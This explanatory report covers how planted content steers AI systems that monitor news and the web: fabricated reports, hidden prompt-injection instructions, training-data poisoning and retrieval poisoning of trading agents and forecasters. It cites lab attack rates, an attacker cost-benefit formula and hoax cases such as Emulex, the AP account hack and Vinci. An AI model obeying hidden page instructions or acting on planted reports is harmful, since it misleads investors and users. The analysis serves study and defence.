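# Planting false content to steer AI systems that monitor the news and the web

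## How AI systems turn public information into decisions

An AI monitor is a system that automatically collects public text, such as news articles, social media posts and web pages, and turns it into an answer, a forecast, an alert or a trade. Investors, analysts, public health agencies and search engine users use these systems. Much of their input comes from strangers, so anyone who can publish has some chance of influencing the output. Planted content is text that someone publishes to change an AI monitor's output. It can be a false news story, a web page written to win a place in AI answers, or a command to a model that human visitors cannot see.

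### The kinds of AI monitor

Keyword-driven trading programs are the oldest of these systems. They scan a news feed for company names and for words that tend to move prices, such as "bankruptcy" or "explosion", and send a buy or sell order within a fraction of a second. They match or score words without following the story.

Most newer monitoring systems use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. In each run, the model works from its context, which consists of the user's question, the operator's instructions and any documents that other software has added.

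*AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that AI trading agents now read market data, write investment theses, decide how much to buy and place orders, in some cases with real money. Several designs copy the staff of a trading firm, with separate models as analyst, researcher, trader and risk manager that debate before an order goes out. Wang and Saxena (2026) built a much simpler agent for their experiments in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, with 130 lines of code around a single call to a cheap model. They argue that this is the realistic set-up for a small investor, because the elaborate designs take minutes to decide, and by then the news has lost its trading value.

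AI forecasters estimate how likely an event is or how far a price will move, and the best of them search the news first. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes two that rank near the top of ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents each run up to six searches and make a forecast. A supervising model then examines where they disagree, runs up to three more searches, and replaces their average with its own forecast only when it is highly confident. The other system, from xAI, makes eight independent forecasts with the Grok model and reports their mean.

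AI search and research assistants, such as the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results and chatbots that search the web, use web pages to answer people's questions. Other systems monitor public information for threats. Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital started HealthMap in 2006 to map disease outbreaks using online news and other informal reports. The GDELT Project turns world news coverage into a database of events such as protests and armed clashes. Security firms run software that collects blog posts, forum threads and vulnerability notices to find signs of new cyber attacks. These monitoring systems usually produce an alert or a database entry for an analyst.

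### One invented article, five steps

Suppose someone writes a false news story saying that a mid-sized drug maker has halted a late-stage trial because patients fell ill. This is a fabricated report, which is planted content that states a false fact in the form of a news item. To have any effect, it must be published, collected, selected, read and acted on.

Publishing a story is easy because it needs only one channel to carry it. Anyone with an account can post on X, Reddit or an investor forum. Zhang and Stadie point out that the commercial news indexes that deployed forecasters search include major publishers alongside paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and low-reputation outlets. Anyone can publish through the last three.

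Next, a crawler (a program that visits web pages and copies them) or a feed from a publisher or data vendor has to pick up the story. For a web page, this is largely a technical matter. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, a page can appear as a supporting link in an AI answer if Google has indexed it and can show it in ordinary search with a snippet, and if the site and its hosting provider let the crawler in. There are "no additional technical requirements." Google's general search policies also apply, but nobody checks the drug-trial story with the drug maker before it enters the index. A trading agent's sources, by contrast, are chosen by its owner. The agents announced by Robinhood (2026), an American retail broker, start with market data and the customer's portfolio. For $8 a month, the customer can add a tool that tracks emerging narratives in social media chatter.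 An agent with no source of news or posts will never receive the drug-trial story.

The next step is retrieval, in which the system searches the collected documents and passes some of them to the model. Most of the text is left out. In the laboratory archives that Zhang and Stadie assembled, two weeks of news came to between 2,867 and 4,521 passages of 220 words, and a simple forecaster read five of them. The search method determines which five. One common method turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then picks the passages closest to the question. With this method, the invented story is one of many passages about the same company. A hybrid method also matches exact words and has a second model re-rank the results, which favours a text about this exact company and event.

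A system that runs more searches gives a page more chances to surface. Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of its search, breaks a question into subtopics and runs many queries at once, according to a Google statement quoted in Solis's *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*. But an indexed page is not guaranteed to appear in the answer, as Search Engine Land noted from Google's documentation. Google also disables AI Overviews for certain news queries, particularly breaking news, and shows a row of original articles instead, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The drug-trial story would therefore have trouble entering an Overview on its first day, but it might do better a week later, when someone asks a broader question about the drug.

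At the reading step, the story's influence depends on how much weight the model gives it relative to everything else in its context. The story may be one passage in five, or one in about 22 for a single agent inside the AIA Forecaster. The model cannot check the story from memory because the supposed event is later than anything in its training data, and a true report from the same morning would be just as unfamiliar. The archive probably doesn't contain a denial yet either, because the company has had no reason to issue one.

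The last step is action, where safeguards vary most between monitoring systems. A forecaster may average the result of a run that relied on the false story with the results of several runs that never found it. A trading agent has spending limits and sometimes needs human approval. Robinhood restricts each agent to the money in a dedicated account and, by default, asks the customer to approve every trade, though the customer can turn this setting off. With a search assistant, the only remaining check is the reader. In the Reuters Institute survey, 9% of respondents across 27 markets used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the sources, so fewer than half of the chatbot users reported checking regularly.

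An AI system may also act on false content days after reading it. Ren and colleagues describe a fictional case in which an agent reads an altered headline about the chip maker NVIDIA on day 1 and saves to its memory that the company's outlook is good. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5, and no one investigates until it takes a loss on day 9. To trace the loss back to the headline, a reviewer needs records of the agent's memory as well as its orders.

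### Four ways in

The drug-trial story took the easiest route, open publication. Its author needed no access to the monitor and no knowledge of how it works, but the story had to get through every step on its content alone.

Taking over or corrupting a trusted source is harder, because it requires a break-in or an accomplice. But the source's reputation then gets the item collected and selected, as it did in 2013 when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena exclude this attacker from their experiments because they consider it too strong, and they treat their results as a lower bound on what such an attacker could do.

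A third method is training-data poisoning, which means placing text where a developer will collect it to train a future model. The model can then repeat the false claim without retrieving it, because it learned the claim in training. Months may pass before the new model appears, and nobody outside the developer can be sure that the text was used to train it. The method is therefore useless for moving a share price the same day, but more plausible for slow political aims.

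Finally, an attacker can plant hidden instructions in a page. These are text meant to command the model that reads the page, and they are often invisible to people. Hidden instructions are one form of prompt injection, the general name for planting commands in a model's input. They take effect at the reading step, so the page still has to reach the model first.

Hidden instructions and fabricated reports can arrive through the same search, on similar-looking pages, but they pose different problems for a defender. A hidden instruction is a command that a web page has no authority to give, such as to drop the current task and recommend a certain share. The operator can set a rule that text from the web is never a command, and can train the model to follow it. A fabricated report contains no command, so an agent that acts on it breaks no rule. Wang and Saxena explain this in terms of an input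 contract, under which the operator has told the agent to treat news as evidence and act on it. An agent that sells after reading a false report of a chief executive's arrest has therefore done exactly what it was told.

They conclude from this that no defence that looks at content alone can separate a well-made fabrication from a genuine breaking report of the same shape, and that an operator who tightens the contract ends up disabling the agent. They argue that only provenance, meaning verifiable evidence of who published an item and where it came from, or the agent's own view of the market can tell the two apart. The claim about content looks right for a story with no internal flaws. Whether provenance and a market view are the only alternatives depends on how quickly the system must act. A trading agent that waits for a second source may miss the price move it is meant to catch, because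 real news also begins with one report. An outbreak monitor or a forecaster looking several months ahead can often wait a day and lose little.

### Exposure and following

How well planted content works on an AI monitor depends on how often the system reads the item and how often it follows the item after reading it. The first rate, called exposure, is the share of runs in which the planted item reaches the text the model reads. Exposure measures the combined result of the first three of the five steps, and following happens in the last two.

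The overall effect is roughly the product of the two, corrected for chance because language models' answers vary somewhat from run to run and some decisions would have changed anyway. Let e be exposure, the share of runs in which the model reads the item, f the share of decisions that change when it has read the item, and b the share that change when it has not. The overall share of decisions that change is e × f + (1 − e) × b. Suppose, as an invented example, that b is 10%. A system that changes 80% of its decisions after reading the item, but finds it in only 20% of runs, changes 24% overall. A more sceptical system that changes only 50% after reading it, but searches widely enough to find it in 90% of runs, changes 46% overall. Searching widely improves forecasts when nothing has been planted, but it also finds more planted content. In laboratory tests by Zhang and Stadie, a single search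 found a false article in about one run in six, while rebuilt versions of the two deployed forecasters found it in about nine in ten.

Published figures are easy to misread because they often cover only whether planted content reaches the system or only whether the system follows it. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which planted content changes the system's decision. Wang and Saxena compute it by adding the false post directly to the agent's input, so the agent is always exposed and the rate measures only how often it follows the post. The reversal rate covers only forecasts that first opposed the attacker's direction, and is the share of these that switch to it. A few studies track planted items through more of the process. In one simulated Bitcoin trading test, which Ren and colleagues summarise, 69% of the false items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the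 trade, or about two in five of those that reached the decision.

### How widely such systems are in use

Adoption has moved fastest in retail trading. In May 2026 Robinhood let technically minded customers connect their own AI agents to its platform, and by late September more than 150,000 had opened accounts for this purpose. On September 29 the company announced agents built into its app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of its roughly 29 million customers would get access that week. Robinhood wrote that the agents were "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers", so the 29 million are potential users. Roberts also reported that agents were "transacting" almost 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's figure counts uses of its tools, which include requests for data.

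Other brokers have done the same, and the human check has weakened. In July, Interactive Brokers (2026) opened its accounts to nearly any AI tool, but the client still had to review each drafted instruction and turn it into an order. Bulusu (2026) reported in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* that by October, connected AI could monitor market developments and submit orders without approval for each trade. Interactive Brokers (2026) says it offers more than 75,000 listed stocks, options and funds. In Europe, Scalable Capital became the first bank to let customers trade with real money through ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* (2026).

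Charles Schwab has been more cautious. It blocks agents that try to log in to accounts on a client's behalf (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). It is also running a limited pilot in which traders connect one approved AI model that may not move client funds (EconoTimes, 2026, *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*). The reach of a fabricated report depends on how many of the connected agents read news or social media posts and how many work from prices alone, but none of these firms has published those figures.

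AI search reaches far more people. Google reported more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews in June 2026 (EconoTimes, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, 2026), and its separate Gemini app has since passed one billion (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Most of that use has little to do with current events. The Reuters Institute found that 10% of people across the markets it surveyed use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source of news.

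## Who plants content, what they gain and what they risk

Planting an item pays when its expected benefit exceeds its cost and its risk. The benefit depends on exposure (e), on the added chance that the system follows the item (d, which is f − b in the earlier formula), and on what a changed decision is worth to the attacker (V). Against this the attacker must set the cost of publishing (C) and the penalty (F), which counts in proportion to the chance of being caught (p):

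Expected gain = e × d × V − C − p × F

### What one item is worth

The dollar amounts in this example are invented, but the rates come from a laboratory test. Across all the stock questions that Zhang and Stadie attacked, a simple forecaster with a hybrid search found the false article in 14.8% of runs, so e is about 0.15. The forecast was reversed in 76% of the runs where it found the article and 20% of the runs where it did not, so d is 0.56. Suppose a reversed forecast is worth $10,000 to the attacker and publishing costs $50. The expected benefit is 0.15 × 0.56 × $10,000 = $840, or $790 after the cost. A $1 million penalty cancels this gain only if the chance of being caught exceeds about 0.08%.

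Even if authorities caught only one attacker in every 1,270, the attempt would be unprofitable on average, provided that each attacker had $1 million to lose. The example also overstates the attacker's gain, because the reversal rates cover only forecasts that first disagreed with the article. If the forecaster would have agreed half the time anyway, the expected gain falls to $370, so anyone a court could punish has little reason to target a single reader.

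The sums change when many systems read the same item, because the attacker still pays for publishing only once.

| Systems that read the same sources | Expected gain before any penalty | Chance of being caught at which a $1 million penalty cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $790 | 0.08% |
| 10 | $8,350 | 0.8% |
| 100 | $83,950 | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | $839,950 | 84% |

With 1,191 or more systems, the expected gain exceeds $1 million, and the penalty would not deter even an attacker certain to pay it.

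In the table, every changed decision is worth $10,000, which is far too generous for trading. Wang and Saxena estimate that someone who traded ahead of the misled agents would make roughly $10 per agent, although each agent places about $16,000 of orders. At $10 a decision, and with the same odds as before, the $50 article needs 60 readers to break even. Trading ahead also requires capital and a broker. An attacker who can only post, which is the kind Wang and Saxena study, makes no money from the trades.

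A fixed penalty is unrealistic too. A false story that misleads a thousand systems does more visible damage than one that misleads a single forecaster, so investigators are more likely to look for its author, and courts can tie fines and restitution to the victims' losses. Both p and F therefore tend to rise with the number of readers. They rise further if the author has left a trail, which depends a good deal on what the author wants.

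### Minutes for a trader, years for a state

Of the people who plant false stories, traders need them to be believed for the shortest time. A trader who has bet on a falling share price needs the story to be believed only until they close the bet, which may take minutes. A later correction doesn't hurt them, and if they expect it, they can also buy shares while the price is low and profit from the recovery. Their risk is that they must take a position before the story appears, and the broker keeps a record of it.

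Bettors on prediction markets have slightly more leeway, because a false story only has to be believed until they sell, and they profit when it proves false. A contract on such a market pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price works as a probability. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) reports laboratory attacks on forecasters built on small open models, using questions whose outcomes were already known. One question was whether China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by June 30. The market price implied a 1% chance. The forecaster's estimate was 15% before the attack and 85% after it read fabricated articles about a draft government directive. Anyone who sold "yes" contracts at 50 cents to programs that trusted this forecast would have kept the 50 cents, because the ban stayed in place.

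Lu and Zhang also point out that even a partial shift in a probability, say of 0.2, is valuable to a manipulator. The formula above counts only reversed decisions, so it understates what a bettor can gain from shifting a forecast without reversing the decision. A bettor may instead target the source that settles the contract, such as a published map of a front line. A false entry there needs to remain only until the exchange pays out.

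Marketers earn a little from each of many AI answers. If a recommendation in an answer is worth $2 to a product's seller, again an invented figure, then with the same odds as before each answer brings in about 17 cents, and the $50 page pays for itself after roughly 300 answers. The page has to stay in the search index and keep its rank for weeks or months, so paid promotion in AI answers requires ongoing upkeep. Outright lies also suit marketers poorly, because the advertised product can be traced to its seller.

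States mostly want effects that last for years, such as a version of a war or an election that AI systems repeat by default. State networks can therefore wait for false content to work its way slowly into training data. But during a crisis, a government might want a false alert to last only an hour. These gains are hard to value in dollars, and a state that cannot measure them may keep paying for a campaign that does not work.

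Companies that manage their image also need a lasting effect, but unlike the others here, they publish under their own names, and regulators and shareholders can sue them over a false statement. So they have good reason to keep the facts and change the wording.

### Companies that write for machine readers

There is good evidence that companies do this. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) examines whether American public companies write their annual reports and other filings differently when they expect software to read them. Companies submit these filings to EDGAR, the online database of the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

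To estimate how many of a filing's readers were machines, the researchers tracked the internet addresses that downloaded EDGAR filings in batches, reasoning that no human staff could read so much. They used past downloads to estimate how many machine downloads a company could expect, then scored each filing on five features that make its contents easier for a program to extract and process. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, machine readability was 0.24 standard deviations higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, that difference would move a typical filing from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Other downloads had no meaningful correlation with readability. Trading in the company's shares also began sooner after publication when machine downloads were high, so at least some of the machine downloads were being used to make trades.

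Choosing words to improve how software scores a file's tone comes closer to manipulation than making the file easier to parse, which deceives nobody. Programs have long scored the mood of financial texts by counting positive and negative words. For years, researchers and practitioners took those words from a general-purpose Harvard dictionary. In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published word lists made for finance, which became a leading standard for software. Cao and colleagues found that, only after 2011, companies with many expected machine downloads used fewer of the words that Loughran and McDonald count as negative. The researchers found no such change for the words on the Harvard list.

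The comparison between the two lists is the most convincing part of the study. After 2011 the companies avoided the words that the new software counted, whereas better news or more cheerful writers should have made the negative words on both lists rarer. The companies also used fewer words that the 2011 lists class as litigious or uncertain, and fewer weak and strong modal words.

The researchers applied the same idea to speech, using software that rates how positive and excited a voice sounds. Managers of companies with more machine readers sounded more positive and excited on conference calls. This correlation is easier to explain away, since such companies may differ in other ways that affect how their managers talk.

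In the published version, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) added a second measure of machine readership, ownership by investors equipped with AI, and a second turning point, the arrival in 2018 of Google's language model BERT. BERT takes account of context, so a company cannot lower the negative sentiment it measures merely by avoiding a list of words. Measured negative sentiment fell after BERT's arrival too. In a summary of the study, Cao reports that the relationship was stronger among companies that gain more from a good impression, for example because they need outside financing, and among companies with a lower risk of litigation. This matches the attacker's calculation applied to a lawful writer, which predicts that the adjustment grows with V and shrinks with p × F.

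This shows that respectable organisations with legal departments adapt once they know how a machine scores them, but not that the software drew false conclusions or that investors lost money. An honest company is left with an awkward choice, because if its competitors trim their negative words and it does not, its filing looks worse by comparison.

### The Emulex hoax

The best-documented case of a fabricated report written for profit predates all the AI monitors described so far. In August 2000 Mark Jakob was a 23-year-old college student in California who had recently worked for Internet Wire, a press release distributor. On August 17 and 18, according to the SEC (2000), he sold short 3,000 shares of Emulex, a technology company, at an average price of $80. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. The share price rose instead, and by August 24 Jakob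 was down more than $97,000.

That evening he emailed Internet Wire from a college computer, posing as a representative of Emulex, and asked it to issue a press release. The release falsely reported that the chief executive had resigned, that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts, and that Emulex would restate its earnings as a loss. Internet Wire sent it out at 9:30 the next morning. According to the SEC, the crash began at 10:13, when a news service ran a headline based on the release. Over the next 16 minutes investors traded 2.3 million shares and the price fell from $103.94 to $43, which erased $2.2 billion of market value. Nasdaq halted trading in the stock at 10:29, after Emulex told it that the release was false. Trading resumed later that day, and the shares closed at $105.75.

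Jakob closed his short position just before the halt, at a profit of more than $54,000. Minutes later he bought 3,500 shares, which he sold on August 28 for a profit of more than $186,000. Over three-quarters of his $241,000 therefore came from the share price's recovery after the truth came out. Other investors lost $110 million, according to the SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001), which is more than $450 for every dollar he made.

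The SEC sued him six days after the hoax, and FBI agents arrested him. In December he pleaded guilty to two counts of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. In the civil settlement, he gave up about $353,000 (his profit, the $97,000 loss he had avoided, and interest) and paid a $102,642 penalty (SEC, 2001). He also agreed to pay more than $100 million in restitution. On August 6, 2001, a judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001).

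In Jakob's case, the formula's result depends heavily on what counts as the penalty. He gained about $338,000 from the hoax, including the loss he avoided, and the civil settlement cost him about $456,000. With the settlement as the whole penalty, the hoax would have lost money on average only if his chance of being caught had exceeded 74%. Adding the full restitution lowers that threshold to about a third of 1%. But the court had frozen only around $400,000 of his assets. It is hard to believe that he could ever have paid $100 million, so for someone in his position prison was the penalty that mattered.

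Jakob deceived people mostly indirectly, through news organisations that repeated the release without checking it. An AI monitor that reads a press-release wire directly could have received it 43 minutes before the crash began.

### What the law forbids

The case was legally simple because Jakob knowingly lied about a listed company and traded on the result. The SEC charged him under the general antifraud provisions of American securities law, of which Rule 10b-5 is the best known. To win under that rule, the SEC must prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact, made a statement misleading by leaving something out, or ran a deceptive scheme. The fact must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The defendant must have acted knowingly or at least recklessly, and the deception must be connected with the purchase or sale of a security. A private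 investor who sues must also show reliance on the deception, but the SEC need not.

The main European Union law is the Market Abuse Regulation of 2014. Under it, spreading information, including rumours, that gives false or misleading signals about a financial instrument counts as manipulation if the person "knew, or ought to have known" that the information was false or misleading. Carelessness can therefore be enough, whereas Rule 10b-5 requires at least recklessness. The maximum fine that national regulators can impose on an individual must be at least €5 million. An accompanying directive requires nearly all member states to treat serious, intentional cases as crimes, with a maximum prison sentence of at least four years.

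Recent American cases suggest what enforcement looks like. In April 2020 a small company called Edison Nation announced that it had secured over $10 million in orders for protective equipment. The true figure was about $2.5 million, according to the SEC (2026). The shares rose from $1.67 to $4.96 by the market open, and a consultant, Brian McFadden, sold stock at a profit of $75,208. He settled in February 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations. He agreed to repay the profit with $28,209 in interest, pay a $50,000 penalty and accept a five-year ban on running public companies. Counting only the money, a similar scheme loses on average only if the chance of being caught is above 49%. In another case, the SEC (2026) accused the promoters of a small solar roofing company of misleading investors and its former chief executive of putting false statements in a press release.

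When prosecutors charge someone over planted content, they do not always rely on the false statement. In January 2024 a group took over the SEC's account on X and falsely announced that the regulator had approved exchange-traded funds holding Bitcoin. Bitcoin's price rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 when the SEC corrected the post. According to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*, Eric Council Jr. had taken control of the phone number linked to the account in return for about $50,000. In May 2025 a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit the money. He had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit aggravated identity theft, an offence that depended on the break-in and would not cover someone who posted the same lie from his own account.

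### Where the law fits poorly

Under both American and European law, the publisher of a false report can be liable without having traded. In the Edison Nation case, the SEC also charged the chief executive, Christopher Ferguson, though it reported no share sales by him. He accepted a $50,000 penalty and the same five-year ban. In practice, investigators can look for people who profited from a price move, but someone who posts a false story as a prank or to hurt a rival leaves no trade to find. The required link with securities is also weaker when a story about a war or an epidemic moves share prices only as a side effect. American prediction markets, where people can bet on such events, operate largely under commodities law, which has its own antifraud rule modelled on Rule 10b-5, while some countries treat the same contracts as gambling.

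Slanted but true statements are harder still. A jury in Los Angeles considered a version of the problem in 2026. Andrew Left ran Citron Research, which published harsh or glowing reports on companies after he took a position in their shares. He then closed the position within hours or days, at prices far from his announced targets. On June 1 the jury convicted him on 13 of 17 counts. The Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme* puts his profits at more than $21 million. The charges carry up to 25 years in prison.

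The case against Andrew Left did not depend on his reports being untrue, as the law firm Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) explains. Prosecutors argued that someone who publicly recommends a trade while secretly planning to do the opposite tells a half-truth. They relied on a 2023 ruling that a commentator who recommends stocks takes on a duty to tell the whole truth. Left replied that he had made no false statements, and that punishing him for not disclosing his trading plans amounted to compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. The trial court rejected these arguments, though Fenwick expected him to raise them again on appeal. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation addresses this conduct more directly. It lists, as an example of manipulation, voicing an opinion about a financial instrument after taking a position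 in it and then profiting from the effect without properly disclosing the conflict of interest.

Critics of the verdict argue that short sellers also expose real frauds. Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, predicted in Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* that the verdict would "scare them into silence." So far some have changed their wording instead. According to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*, the short-selling firm Muddy Waters used to state that it meant to start closing "a substantial majority" of its positions once a report was out, and has since added "possibly all". A publisher who discloses the position and keeps to the facts is probably safe, even if the text is entirely one-sided.

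The companies that Cao and colleagues studied face even less legal risk, because they hide no trades and a filing does not become false when a company chooses one accurate word over another. It is unclear how the law treats text that misleads only software. American courts ask what would matter to a reasonable investor, which is a test about people. A page that a person would read correctly, but that causes a trading program to sell, might still count as a deceptive scheme. That argument seems reasonable for a hidden instruction, which serves no honest purpose, but it is much weaker for careful phrasing.

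Regulators largely cannot punish foreign states. The Market Abuse Regulation covers conduct outside the Union if it concerns an instrument traded there, but a regulator cannot easily collect a fine from another government or bring its officials to trial. Most state campaigns also have nothing to do with securities, so neither body of law applies to them. For a state, p × F is therefore close to zero, and the decision depends on whether the effect is worth the cost of publishing.

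## Fake headlines and fast trading programs

Since Mark Jakob's fake press release about Emulex in 2000, false headlines have moved individual stocks, the oil price and the American stock market as a whole, usually for a few minutes. People played a large part in most of these episodes. Commentators tend to blame trading programs that read the news, but the evidence is weaker than the frequency of that claim suggests.

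### How a program trades on a headline

A news-trading program reads a machine-readable feed, a stream of news in a fixed format that software can process. By 2013, Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters both sold such feeds, as Gandel (2013) explained in *Tweet Retreat*. These services give individual words a sentiment score, and the trading program adds up the scores. As an invented example, suppose "explosions" scores −4, "injured" scores −3, and the program sells whenever a story from an approved source scores below −5. A headline with both words scores −7, so the program sends a sell order within milliseconds. The program sells a company's shares if the headline names that company, and might sell a fund that tracks the whole market if the headline names the White House.

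A cruder program skips the scores and looks for a fixed combination of words, such as "explosion" and "White House". In *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013), a programmer at a high-speed trading firm said that any computer science student could write one in less than a day. But such programs were far from universal. In 2012 Chris Malloy, a Harvard professor, estimated that nearly a third of high-frequency trading firms were considering feeding news articles and similar material into their programs. According to Gandel, most trading programs responded only to specific events, such as the monthly jobs report.

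The first sell orders then affect programs that don't read news. Momentum programs sell because the price is falling. Market makers, firms that post standing offers to buy and sell and earn the difference between the two prices, withdraw their offers when they suspect that news has made those prices out of date. With fewer offers left, each sale moves the price more, so a few early sellers, human or automated, can cause a much larger fall than their own orders would otherwise produce.

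### An old bankruptcy story

Nobody seems to have meant any harm in 2008. According to the Los Angeles Times' *United it fell*, someone looking up airline cancellation policies late one night came across a December 2002 Chicago Tribune article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company. On Sunday, September 7, the article apparently appeared among the most viewed business stories on the website of Florida's Sun-Sentinel newspaper. Google News's crawler found the article, which had no clear date, and added it to the index.

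The next morning, a reporter at a small financial publisher searched Google for "bankruptcy 2008". The firm's president said in an account carried by Catholic Online that the United story came up first and was dated that day. According to Schaper (2008), a Tribune spokesman countered that the content clearly related to 2002. One clue was that the story gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the stock was trading at around $12.

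*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) gives a timeline of what followed. The publisher posted a summary to Bloomberg's service for professionals at about 10:53, when the shares stood at $11.85. The price began to fall steeply at about 10:57 and by 11:00 had reached $3, 76% below Friday's close. Bloomberg News ran its own headline at 11:03, after the low. The price had already recovered to about $8 when Nasdaq halted trading at 11:07. Bloomberg carried United's denial at 11:16. Trading resumed at 12:30 near $11.25, and the shares closed at $10.92, down 11.2%.

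Estimates of the damage differ mainly because they cover different companies. When share prices were at their lowest, United alone had lost about $1.2 billion in market value, and United and four other large airlines had together lost about $3.5 billion. *Sell the rumour, buy the fact?* (Marshall, Visaltanachoti and Cooper, 2014) puts the loss at $4.2 billion across airline stocks and United's suppliers.

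The correction did not restore the price at once. To estimate where United's shares would have traded without the story, Carvalho and colleagues modelled the shares' returns using those of the stock market, the airline industry and crude oil. The model explained about 40% of the variation. After three trading sessions the shares were still more than two standard deviations below the model's estimate, and reached it only on the seventh day. The researchers found no support for explaining the delay by reduced trading liquidity, doubts about the quality of information on United, or the banking crisis, in which Lehman Brothers failed a week after the story appeared.

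The timing suggests that human readers sold first, although the times are approximate. A program watching Bloomberg's service for the word "bankruptcy" would have reacted in well under a second, but about four minutes passed between the summary and the fall. Once the fall began, investors made many more trades but not larger ones, and spread them over more exchanges, according to a study by Lei and Li that Carvalho and colleagues cite. This pattern is consistent with automated selling but does not prove it.

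### The hacked Associated Press account

On April 23, 2013, at 13:07:50 New York time, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) reports that a Toronto-listed fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by 0.95% in just over two minutes. At 13:10:02, an AP reporter tweeted that hackers had taken over the account, and prices recovered as fast as they had fallen.

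The usual figure for the loss in the S&P 500's value is $136.5 billion, though WatersTechnology's *2013 Review* gives $121 billion. The companies in the index were then worth about $14 trillion, so a fall of 0.95% comes to about $133 billion. The two published figures probably differ because they are based on slightly different starting points or lows.

Rogow stated as fact that a keyword program had set off the selling. He suspected a small firm, but he relied on the opinions of programmers and traders, and regulators had not identified any firm almost two weeks later. Gary Gensler, who chaired the American derivatives regulator, said the hoax underscored the need to look at regulating automated trading, according to Firstpost's *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack, US regulator says* (2013). He was expressing a general concern about such programs, not reporting a finding about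 this case.

Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, concluded instead that people probably made the first trades and that programs joined in once prices moved. He told Gandel that the first high-frequency firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas their programs normally respond within milliseconds. But the delay does not rule out Rogow's suspect, because a small firm's program might have received tweets slowly or waited until other accounts repeated the news.

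Baldauf and Mollner had better data, from Toronto Stock Exchange records that show which brokers took part in most trades, second by second. They rated the brokers by speed and compared their trading after the tweet with that morning's. In the half-minute around the tweet, a typical fast broker's standing offers filled about 12 fewer lots (usually 100 shares each) per second, relative to a slow broker's. Over the next two minutes, they filled about 46 more. Fast market makers had withdrawn their outdated offers, left slower ones to trade at the old prices, and returned at the new ones. They pulled back even from securities whose prices did not change. The researchers suggest this may be because their programs could only partly interpret the news.

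This is good evidence that fast programs shaped the fall, but it cannot show who sent the first sell order, because each broker may trade for many clients. In *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, Karppi and Crawford concluded that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the trading programs make causal claims difficult. Their caution still seems right. Settling the question would require the trading firms' order logs and probably their code.

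Some programs that read Twitter did not sell. According to Rogow, they also checked where tweets came from, whether other verified sources agreed and how the wider market was moving. When nothing confirmed the AP's tweet, they automatically stopped trading.

### The false Vinci press release

The best-documented case is French, because the financial markets regulator, the AMF, investigated the news agency that spread the false story. At 16:05 on November 22, 2016, Bloomberg's Paris office received an email that looked like a press release from Vinci, a large construction company. It claimed that an internal audit had found irregular transfers of €2.49 billion in the 2015 accounts alone, and that Vinci had dismissed its finance director. Two journalists on the desk that publishes instant headlines sent out the first one at 16:06:04. They had not finished reading the 590-word release, according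 to the AMF's *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* (2019). Vinci's shares fell by 18.28% in eight minutes.

At 16:08 a colleague who used to cover Vinci warned the Bloomberg journalists that someone had sent Bloomberg a false Vinci release in 2014. He also saw that the web domain in the new release was not Vinci's. At 16:10 Bloomberg reached a Vinci spokesman, who denied the story. The first correction came four minutes later. At 16:27 a second forged email arrived, in which Vinci appeared to denounce the hoax, and Bloomberg published several items after receiving it. Vinci issued its real denial at 17:02, and the shares closed more than 4% down, according to the AMF.

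Bloomberg's software marked emails from unregistered senders in red, but Bloomberg had registered only eight of the 40 companies in France's main share index, and Vinci was not one of them. As a result, the warning appeared on genuine releases from most large companies, and a journalist could dismiss it with one click. One of the two journalists did not use the software.

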